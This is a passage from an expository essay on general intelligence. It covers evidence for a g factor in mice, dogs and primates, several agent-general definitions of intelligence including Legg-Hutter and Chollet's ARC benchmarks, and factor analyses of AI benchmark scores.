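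Burkart and colleagues put the average correlation between working memory and g at 0.72. That fits process overlap theory well, but it would also fit if working memory were itself the single cause. Genetic evidence is harder to reconcile with Thomson's theory. According to *Learning Abilities and Disabilities* (2007), genetic correlations between different mental abilities are above 0.50 and often near 1.0, so largely the same genes affect verbal, spatial and memory skills. If Thomson's abilities were genetically independent, these correlations should be about as modest as those between the tests. But high genetic correlations don't necessarily mean there is a single underlying ability. A gene that changes how brain cells work in general could affect thousands of abilities at once, and under mutualism a genetic advantage in one process would spread to others.

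This evidence strongly supports the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between scores on different mental tests, but it does not establish psychological g, a single general ability behind those correlations. Spearman's measurements are also consistent with people having only separate abilities, as long as different tests draw on some of the same abilities or the abilities develop together.

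### Mice, dogs and apes

To test for g in crows, researchers need the scores of many crows on several tasks. A single crow bending a wire into a hook is not evidence for or against it. In such studies, "general" means that an individual who learns one task quickly tends to learn the others quickly too. Burkart and colleagues distinguish this from general intelligence in a broad sense, which they define by reasoning and flexible behaviour, and they argue that researchers have to show in each species that the two go together.

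Mice have been the main subjects because laboratories can test them in large numbers. In the standard battery, a mouse learns to fear a signal that comes before something unpleasant, act in time to avoid it, run a maze, tell odours apart, and find its way in a pool of water. In the first study to use this battery, in 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice and found a general factor (g) that explained 38% of the variance. In 2008, the figure was again 38% in a sample of 241 mice, part of which also showed a separate spatial factor. Burkart and colleagues list 18 mouse studies. Only one found no g, and another found it only after dropping the control tasks.

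Matzel and colleagues tested whether the high scorers were just bolder or fitter by giving 43 mice 21 further tests, including measures of running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. General activity, fear and physical fitness didn't account for g. Exploration correlated with g, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without raising their g.

Two results suggest that g involves more than simple learning. In a study of 26 mice, those with higher g were better at working out an efficient way to search a complex maze and at inferring by elimination what a new item stood for. In another study, of 29 mice, training in working memory raised g, mostly by improving attention, and had less effect when it demanded less attention. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, point out that experiments on the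 causes of g are feasible only in animals, and that the training experiment supports process overlap theory, though its sample was small.

The evidence from dogs is thinner. Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams (2016) timed 68 border collies on four routes around a barrier, and tested whether they followed a pointing hand and chose the larger of two amounts of food. The general factor explained 17% of the variation. A later study, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, also found a common factor above several separate abilities. It describes this factor as "presently only a statistical construct" until other evidence ties it to general intelligence.

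*General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, a species of monkey, on 11 tasks, including tests of self-control, memory and number. Burkart and colleagues report that the study found a general factor and no separate factors below it.

Chimpanzees have produced conflicting results. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) found g in 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks, and the results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) had used 15 similar tasks on 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. They found two factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children, and g in neither. The result for the children makes this weak evidence against g in chimpanzees, because the same tasks also failed to reveal it in the species where researchers are surest of it. (Mutualism offers another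 reading, on which two-year-olds are too young to show much of a general factor.)

### How strong the correlations are

For a given average correlation between tests, the first factor explains a larger share of the variance when there are fewer tests. This makes it misleading to compare the share g explains in mice (30 to 40%) with the share in people (about 40%), which Burkart and colleagues describe as similar. A mouse battery has about five tasks, and five tasks can give 38% with an average correlation of 0.22, about half the human figure of 0.45. Five human tests with an average correlation of 0.45 would give 56%.

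Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, avoided the problem by analysing the correlations directly. The 555 correlations they collected from animal studies averaged 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287, which they call "relatively weak support" for general intelligence. With five tasks, the formula turns an average correlation of 0.185 into 35%, so a typical animal result of 30 to 40% is about what such weak correlations produce.

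*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) describes a standard by which some researchers count a factor as g if every task loads on it positively and it explains more than 30% of the variance. The second condition is very easy to meet. With four tasks, a factor explains 25% of the variance even if the tasks are unrelated, and an average correlation of 0.07 is enough to reach 30%. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* (2020), a factor from four tasks given to pheasants explained 35%, although the correlations between tasks ranged only from −0.17 to 0.24. That factor failed the first condition, because telling visual patterns apart loaded in the opposite direction from the other three tasks.

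A low average correlation between tasks might still hide a real general factor if animals' scores are unreliable, and Spearman's formula estimates how much unreliability lowers the correlation. If a mouse's score on each task correlated at only 0.4 with a repeat of the same task, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.185/0.4 = 0.46, which is as high as in people. A mouse's performance can vary from day to day, and experimenters can't tell it to concentrate. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (2018), which gathered 44 studies of 25 species to find out how consistent animals are, notes that little was known about this. The formula can't make negative correlations positive, though, and unreliable scores make it harder to establish that a general factor is absent without showing that one is present.

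Even a solid correlation between animals' scores on different tasks may not reflect general intelligence, because many of the tasks reward the same simple skill, learning to associate one thing with another. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of wild birds, lists this among the main criticisms of animal g. A mouse that quickly learns to associate a smell with food and a sound with a shock may have one good ability that the battery measures several times.

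### Comparing whole species

Other researchers compare the averages of species instead of the scores of individuals, and call the resulting factor G. It is "general" in the sense that species that do well at one kind of problem tend to do well at others. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, and a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) used reports of behaviour in 62 primate species, mostly how often observers had recorded them inventing behaviours, learning from each other, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. One factor explained 65% of the variance and correlated with brain size.

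These percentages are high partly because the species were so different. Burkart and colleagues warn that a more varied sample raises the share of variance explained, and a sample that runs from lemurs to gorillas varies much more than a group of laboratory mice. A general factor across species (G) also doesn't imply one within a species (g). Chimpanzees could outperform lemurs on every task even if the chimpanzees that were better with tools were no better than other chimpanzees at deception.

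When researchers test individuals from several species on the same tasks, G often fails to appear. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) used data from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues report that most of the variation depended on the species and on the kind of task, which isn't the pattern expected from a general factor. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisy, and that species of similar overall ability may differ mainly in their specialities. This is reasonable, but it makes G hard to refute with samples of this size.

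### The case for specialised abilities

Many biologists expect animal minds to consist of separate adaptations, each for one recurring problem. Evolution can add a specialised ability without disturbing the others, and the animal can respond quickly without a long period of learning. Birds that hide food, for example, have excellent memories for places. Such adaptations typically don't help with problems they did not evolve to solve. Some behaviour that looks clever is narrow and very rigid. When something interrupts a digging wasp as it measures a hole for its larva and prey, the wasp has to begin the whole routine again.

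Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that Burkart and colleagues confuse a statistical pattern with the way a mind works. They write that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection in the title of their paper, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Arden was one of the two researchers who had reported g in border collies.

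The objection is correct, and the inference fails in both directions. A mouse that was well fed when young may have longer legs, a better memory and a sharper sense of smell, even if separate parts of the brain handle memory and smell. Differences in early feeding could therefore produce a positive manifold among mice with no general ability behind it. If every pigeon solved every problem with one all-purpose learning mechanism, and the mechanism worked equally well in all of them, pigeons would have no g. "General" in this debate refers to a process that works across many kinds of problem, and correlations between individuals are at best indirect evidence of one.

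Burkart and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They point out that a specialised skill needn't come from a specialised adaptation, because animals can learn a skill and practise it until it becomes automatic, as people do with algebra. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. They therefore propose looking at how skills vary within a species. An evolved adaptation should be much the same in every member, but skills that come from general learning should depend on where and with whom an animal grew up.

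## Definitions meant to cover any agent

A g score ranks a person among other people, or a mouse among other mice, so it can't place an octopus or a machine on the same scale as a person. Several researchers have proposed definitions that apply to any single agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The most mathematical definition mainly measures breadth of ability, while the others mostly treat general intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks.

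### Reward across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed a collection of experts' definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They couldn't assume that every agent understands instructions, so they used rewards, as animal trainers do. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can learn this and adjust its guess.

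Their formula for an agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. (Unequal weights also keep the measure clear of the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages over all problems with equal weight.)

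The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is the best. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but its fifth number is 58. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter wanted agents to gain, on average, from preferring simple rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for Legg and Hutter's formula.

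Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist earns half the possible reward in each. A specialist earns all of it in the 3-bit environment and nothing elsewhere.

| Program length | Weight | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 = 0.031 | 0.0156 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 = 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
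| Total | | 0.079 | 0.125 |

The specialist wins, although it fails in two environments out of three. Legg and Hutter expected specialists such as Deep Blue to do badly. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue would fail in very simple environments where even a program that just tallies which actions were rewarded would do well. They are right about specialists in complicated tasks, but the formula has no bonus for breadth, so a specialist in the simplest environment can beat a generalist.

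### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is very short. Suppose another language makes the program for the specialist's environment 10 bits long and the program for the former 10-bit environment 3 bits long. The specialist now scores 0.001 and the generalist still scores 0.079, so the generalist ranks higher even though neither agent has changed.

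The choice of language matters little when only measuring complexity. Any language can run a translator for any other, so program lengths differ by at most the translator's length. In this formula, however, program length is in the exponent, so a difference of 7 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

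In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the score is "entirely subjective". For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, a reference machine can give almost all the weight to an environment that gives full reward forever if the agent's first action is to do nothing, and no reward ever otherwise. The same method brings AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on one machine, close to the minimum score on another.

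Such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter think they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A definition could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but choosing the standard raises the same problem.

Leike and Hutter also show that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Such an agent would rank higher than the other on any reference machine. But whenever two agents behave differently, one computable environment rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does, and another does the reverse.

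None of this makes the word "intelligent" ambiguous. Which of two cars is faster also depends on what one measures their speed against, but "fast" keeps its meaning. For cars, the road is the obvious choice, but intelligence has no obvious equivalent. One could use the situations people meet in life, or those an octopus meets on the seabed, which would probably give a different ranking.

The definition also has a practical difficulty, because nobody can calculate the score. No general method finds the shortest program for an environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

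### Efficiency in acquiring skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what was built into the system (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

Suppose two players reach the same level of skill at a new card game, one after two rounds and the other after ten million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent. A program that plays just as well because its designers built in the winning strategy gets no credit for intelligence, since its skill was a prior. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that intelligence is a process and skill is its output.

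He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that loose squares fall to the bottom, or that the largest shape changes colour. The puzzles need little prior knowledge beyond objects, counting and simple geometry, and each one has its own rule.

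AI systems did poorly on these puzzles for years. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set than the original, the winning entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the 2026 winner, a system by Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the final prize.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces puzzles with games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and nobody tells it the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, measures efficiency by the number of actions an agent needs the first time it plays a game. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the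 best verified score from a leading model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July.

By September the games were nearly solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness preserves only the notes the model writes, while the other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal reports similar pairs of scores for later models.

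| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. The adapter is probably fairer for comparing models with people, because people playing the game remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

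A definition for any agent also has to specify what counts as part of the agent. This is unclear for an LLM, whose memory, unlike an animal's, depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues scored 99% on the public games with models older than GPT-6 Astra, without changing the models. They had the models write each game's rules as a program and check the program's predictions against what happened.

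*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that learned a game while its parameters stayed fixed. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. A system can therefore acquire a skill without changing its parameters, as long as it can record what it learns elsewhere.

### What the ARC scores leave out

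Chollet's definition accounts for priors and experience, but a count of actions measures neither. GPT-6 Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text before it saw its first game. Evolution and years of living among objects that move and block each other had also prepared the human testers. Nobody has a common unit for measuring these two kinds of preparation. The scores show that some models can learn an unfamiliar game in as few moves as people do, which is an important part of intelligence as Chollet defined it, but not all of it.

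Systems also use resources other than moves. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $19,000 in computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

Another objection, made in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that the tests may reward a knack for one kind of puzzle. Results from some very narrow systems support this. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network trained only on ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It solved 44% of the public puzzles in the first version of the test, but only 7% in the second. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that searches for short rules without a neural network. It solved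 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, about the same as the third-best private score of 2025.

These results are evidence against using an ARC score as a measure of general intelligence. They are weaker evidence against the definition, which requires efficiency over a range of tasks, because a network that can learn only grid puzzles has a very small range, however quickly it learns them.

ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect score on its tests as conclusive either. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses its tests to look for whatever gap remains. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones. The new test fits ARC Prize's existing definition, since success at one family of games can't show that a system can acquire any skill,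 though critics could still call it moving the goalposts.

### Achieving a novel goal

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) find Chollet's definition too narrow, because learning is only one of many human mental abilities, and Legg and Hutter's too loose, because it doesn't require the goals to be new. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceiving and thinking. They define artificial intelligence the same way, but replace the person with an "artificial system" and perceiving and thinking with computation.

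"Maximal" means that the definition concerns what an agent can do at its best, not what it usually does. A highly intelligent person may rarely engage in intellectual activity. Gignac and Szodorai put the correlation between people's intelligence and their typical intellectual engagement at only about 0.45.

This is a version of the view that people and machines have one property in different forms. One could object that a definition that includes two different processes is two definitions with similar wording. But nearly all of the definition's content is in the shared part, the capacity to achieve a novel goal, which would apply to a crow without any change.

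Gignac and Szodorai use the word "novel" to separate intelligence from achievement. A pupil who passes an algebra exam after a year of algebra lessons has shown achievement, whereas solving a kind of problem that nobody has taught them would show intelligence. In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai judged that AI systems had shown artificial achievement, and perhaps expertise, but that there was far less evidence of artificial intelligence. They attributed this to how developers trained and tested the systems.

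### Establishing that a task is new

Whether that verdict still holds depends on which tasks are new to a model, and the training data of a model trained on much of the internet may include almost anything. Novelty comes in degrees. When a calculator multiplies two numbers for the first time, the calculation is new, but it is the kind of task the calculator was designed for. Gignac and Szodorai set a much stricter standard for tests, in which examinees ideally shouldn't even know what type of question to expect.

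ARC Prize (2026) keeps a set of games hidden so that no model can have memorised them. This makes each question new, but once a test is famous, secrecy can't make the type of question unfamiliar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's contest, concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited to areas their knowledge covered, and that this had led to new forms of contamination. In 2026, 8,466 teams entered the ARC contests, and developers can train a model on any number of similar puzzles. For a model trained this way, a hidden ARC puzzle may be just another example of a familiar type.

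Tests of people have the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who has practised pattern puzzles will do better on an IQ test that contains them. But a tester can ask people what they have practised, and a person can read only a small fraction of the web in a lifetime.

Unsolved problems give a better guarantee, because their answers can't be in the training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, Anthropic's model. The models may well have learned the techniques from existing papers, but human mathematicians learn techniques that way too.

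These proofs and the games make the 2024 verdict hard to maintain for the best models of late 2026, which have achieved goals that were new by any reasonable standard. Much of their everyday work, such as summarising reports, could still be artificial achievement, and a good score on a familiar test still doesn't distinguish that from intelligence.

### Limited resources and many domains

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings despite "insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that already has the answer, or has time to try every possibility, doesn't need intelligence in this sense. Gignac and Szodorai like the part about insufficient knowledge, since it implies novelty, but think adaptation covers too much.

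Legg and Hutter object to the part about resources. They argue that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they no longer ran short of resources. They add that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

The computer example is a good objection to Wang's definition. The rat example works better against definitions that measure intelligence by efficiency, but only if efficiency means using a small brain or little energy, rather than needing little experience. If the rat learned to read from ten books and a child needed a thousand, many people would call the rat cleverer. Legg and Hutter themselves note that their measure favours agents that learn quickly from data.

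Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, defines general intelligence as whatever lets people learn so many domains that evolution didn't prepare them for. He compares people with bees, which build hives by instinct, and beavers, which build dams by instinct. Neither animal can learn to build what the other builds. People have neither instinct, but they can learn to build both structures, along with bridges and violins. Yudkowsky treats general intelligence as a matter of degree and distinguishes it from human-level performance, since a mind could learn across very many domains and still be worse than people at most of them.

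The account depends on how one counts domains. Multiplication and long division could be one domain or two, and a long enough list of kinds of arithmetic would make a calculator look versatile. Choosing a list of domains therefore raises the same problem as choosing a reference machine, although most people would agree on a rough list much more readily than on a programming language.

### Four cases

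Four examples show where the definitions differ: a pocket calculator, an aquarium octopus that learns to unscrew a jar to reach a crab, a child who learns a new card game in two rounds, and an imaginary AI model that does thousands of tasks well but needs a million examples to learn one more.

| Definition | Calculator | Octopus | Child | Broad, slow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Unknown | Unknown | Probably high |
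| Chollet | None | Some | High | Low |
| Gignac and Szodorai | None | Some | High | Low |
| Wang | None | Some | High | Low |
| Yudkowsky | None | Some | High | Low |

All five definitions exclude the calculator or rank it near the bottom (Legg and Hutter's does so on any ordinary reference machine). This improves on McCarthy's definition, which counted a calculator's behaviour as intelligent.

Measuring an octopus's intelligence is harder than deciding which definition covers it. Legg and Hutter point out that an experimenter can't explain the goal to an animal, so a test can't easily separate learning what the task is from solving it. An octopus that ignores a jar of food may be unable to open it, or may not be hungry. Chollet's definition also requires an allowance for priors, and an octopus has an advantage with jars because it has eight flexible arms and habitually pries open shells.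 Gignac and Szodorai wrote one definition for humans and one for artificial systems. Strictly, neither covers an octopus, but a third would be easy to add.

The child rates highly under every definition except the mathematical one. Legg and Hutter say it's hard to know how people would score on that one. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not score much lower than a person. That would be awkward, because the definition is based on what experts say about human intelligence.

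The broad but slow model scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure if its training covered enough of the heavily weighted environments. It scores low under the other definitions because it learns almost nothing from a task it hasn't prepared for. Readers will choose between these ratings according to whether they think of intelligence as competence in most things or as quickness in learning new ones.

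The models of late 2026 needed far more text in training than anyone could read in a lifetime, but one of them, GPT-6 Astra, then learned most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person. By Chollet's definition, such a model is a slow learner if we count its experience from the start of training, but a fast one if we count from the first move of the game.

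## Whether AI models show a general factor

Researchers have now tested hundreds of AI models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. They can therefore look for a positive manifold among models, as Spearman did among schoolchildren. General intelligence here still means the statistical factor. That factor is easy to find in AI models and is usually stronger than in people, but its cause is much less clear.

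### 591 language models

In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were closely related, because developers often train an existing model a little further or merge two. Such models score alike on everything, which can inflate the correlations. Ilić and Gignac used a clustering program to remove the most obvious duplicates, and another 264 models were no longer on the site three months later. For the strictest sample, they also treated two models as duplicates if they were the same size and their names differed by at most 20 single-character edits, which left 591 models. The name rule is crude, since 20 edits can turn one short name into almost any other, but the results hardly changed in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models.

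The 12 tests covered school mathematics, reading, common sense and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. The correlations between them were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

Ilić and Gignac considered two mundane explanations for the difference. First, the models' scores were more reliable, with a median reliability of 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for human tests in practice. Second, all 12 tests were verbal, and verbal tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 even in people. They doubted that either fully explained the difference. Together, however, the two could account for most of it, because Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the correlation between verbal tests to between 0.69 and 0.80 in people, but only to 0.75 in the models.

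The factor scores rose with the number of parameters. The correlation was 0.54, or 0.62 when calculated from ranks. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters, with slower improvement after that.

Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. Their tests of fluid ability were weak. Two consisted of mathematics problems, and in the third the models had to identify the most likely continuation of a scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", partly because the tests were so narrow. They also thought the models might be showing only artificial achievement.

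They would otherwise have been willing to use "artificial general intelligence" for a positive manifold among AI systems at any level of ability. The term usually implies far more ability than these models had, since they averaged only 18% on a test of grade-school mathematics. The study's sample dates from early 2024, and half the models in it had no more than about 7 billion parameters.

### The factor over time

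Krakauer tracked the general factor across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, using 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

He then left out the science benchmark and analysed each period separately.

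| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that they added a second dimension, because they did especially well at hard mathematics and science without a matching gain in recall.

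The figure of 64% is based on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. Once each benchmark's average is subtracted, the scores of four models can vary in only three independent directions, so the first component would average about 60% even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated. The 64% is therefore compatible with a general factor that has weakened or with none at all.

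The earlier decline is better supported. On all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. A few unusual models could still account for much of that fall.

The correlation between programming and a harder test of general knowledge was only 0.04, but this is weak evidence that the two abilities are nearly independent. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.69. Recent models had also come close to the maximum on the programming test, and a test on which every model does well can't correlate strongly with any other.

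Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the five main benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as hidden specialisation, in which models gain on one kind of task at the expense of another. But most of the negative average comes from the arithmetic of the subtraction. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, which with five benchmarks is enough to produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school mathematics and programming (0.53).

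He concludes that AI is moving towards a wider variety of abilities rather than towards AGI. This follows only if general intelligence means the general factor. If every company released a model that matched people at everything, the models would score alike and the factor would disappear, as it would in a town of identical people.

### Larger and newer data sets

Later analyses have more models and still find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor with 75% of the variance in 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance among the 96 configurations with complete scores. (A configuration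 is a model at one setting, such as high or low effort, so some of the 96 are the same model counted more than once.)

Standard tests for the number of factors indicated only one in Zhu's data. But when Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted it from the other eleven, three factors usually did slightly better than one. This advantage appeared with the simple linear methods that predicted best, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. The benchmarks for professional work didn't form a separate factor.

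Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the cells empty. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation wherever the data were complete. Scores on just five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other published scores with a typical error of about four points. (They also give Ilić and Gignac's 65.6% as 85%, which is a mistake.)

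The research group Epoch AI puts models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which fits the scores by giving each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for those of different kinds.

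The factor weakens when the models are more alike. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) found that one factor dominates when weak and strong models are analysed together, but that on three sets of leaderboards the top half of models varied along the equivalent of three to five dimensions. Some of this is expected, just as height predicts basketball skill quite well among all adults but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The result also depends on the benchmarks. On a more varied set of 31, all 49 leading models varied along the equivalent of about seven dimensions, and the top half along the equivalent of under six.

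### Why the scores rise together

A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, so a sample that includes models from both years will show a strong general factor, whatever the reason for the progress. In the same way, a school that tests everyone from age 5 to 15 will find that vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing a ball all correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three.

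The trend over time explains only part of the factor. When Krakauer subtracted that trend from every score, the first component's share of the variance on five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half the variation in the leading factor. Removing its effect reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to about 60%.

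Size may also explain some of the correlation, because companies often release large and small models together. Zhu reports that on an older leaderboard, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as in people. But this adjustment would be a mistake if larger networks develop one ability that helps with everything, because it would remove the effect researchers are looking for.

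Different models also learn from much of the same text. A developer who collects more of the web, or filters it better, gets more chemistry, history and computer code at once. Scores in these subjects would then rise together even if the model learned each one separately.

Finally, companies know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and can train for each of them. Children of rich parents may be better than average at piano, tennis and French because their parents paid for lessons in all three. Models' scores in different subjects would be correlated in the same way if the richest companies bought the most training in every subject.

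Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extremes, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one, in which benchmark scores look nearly the same. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower it. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all.

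The article gives slight evidence for the contingent world. The first component accounted for about half the variance in Epoch AI's data, and a second was much weaker. Models that ranked high on the second component were good at operating computers and completing long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, whose concentration on coding had evidently not made them exceptional at mathematics. But the second component was only borderline significant, and the pattern dates from 2025, so it may not hold for newer models.

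Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that no developer has trained for. If the scores still followed the general component, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

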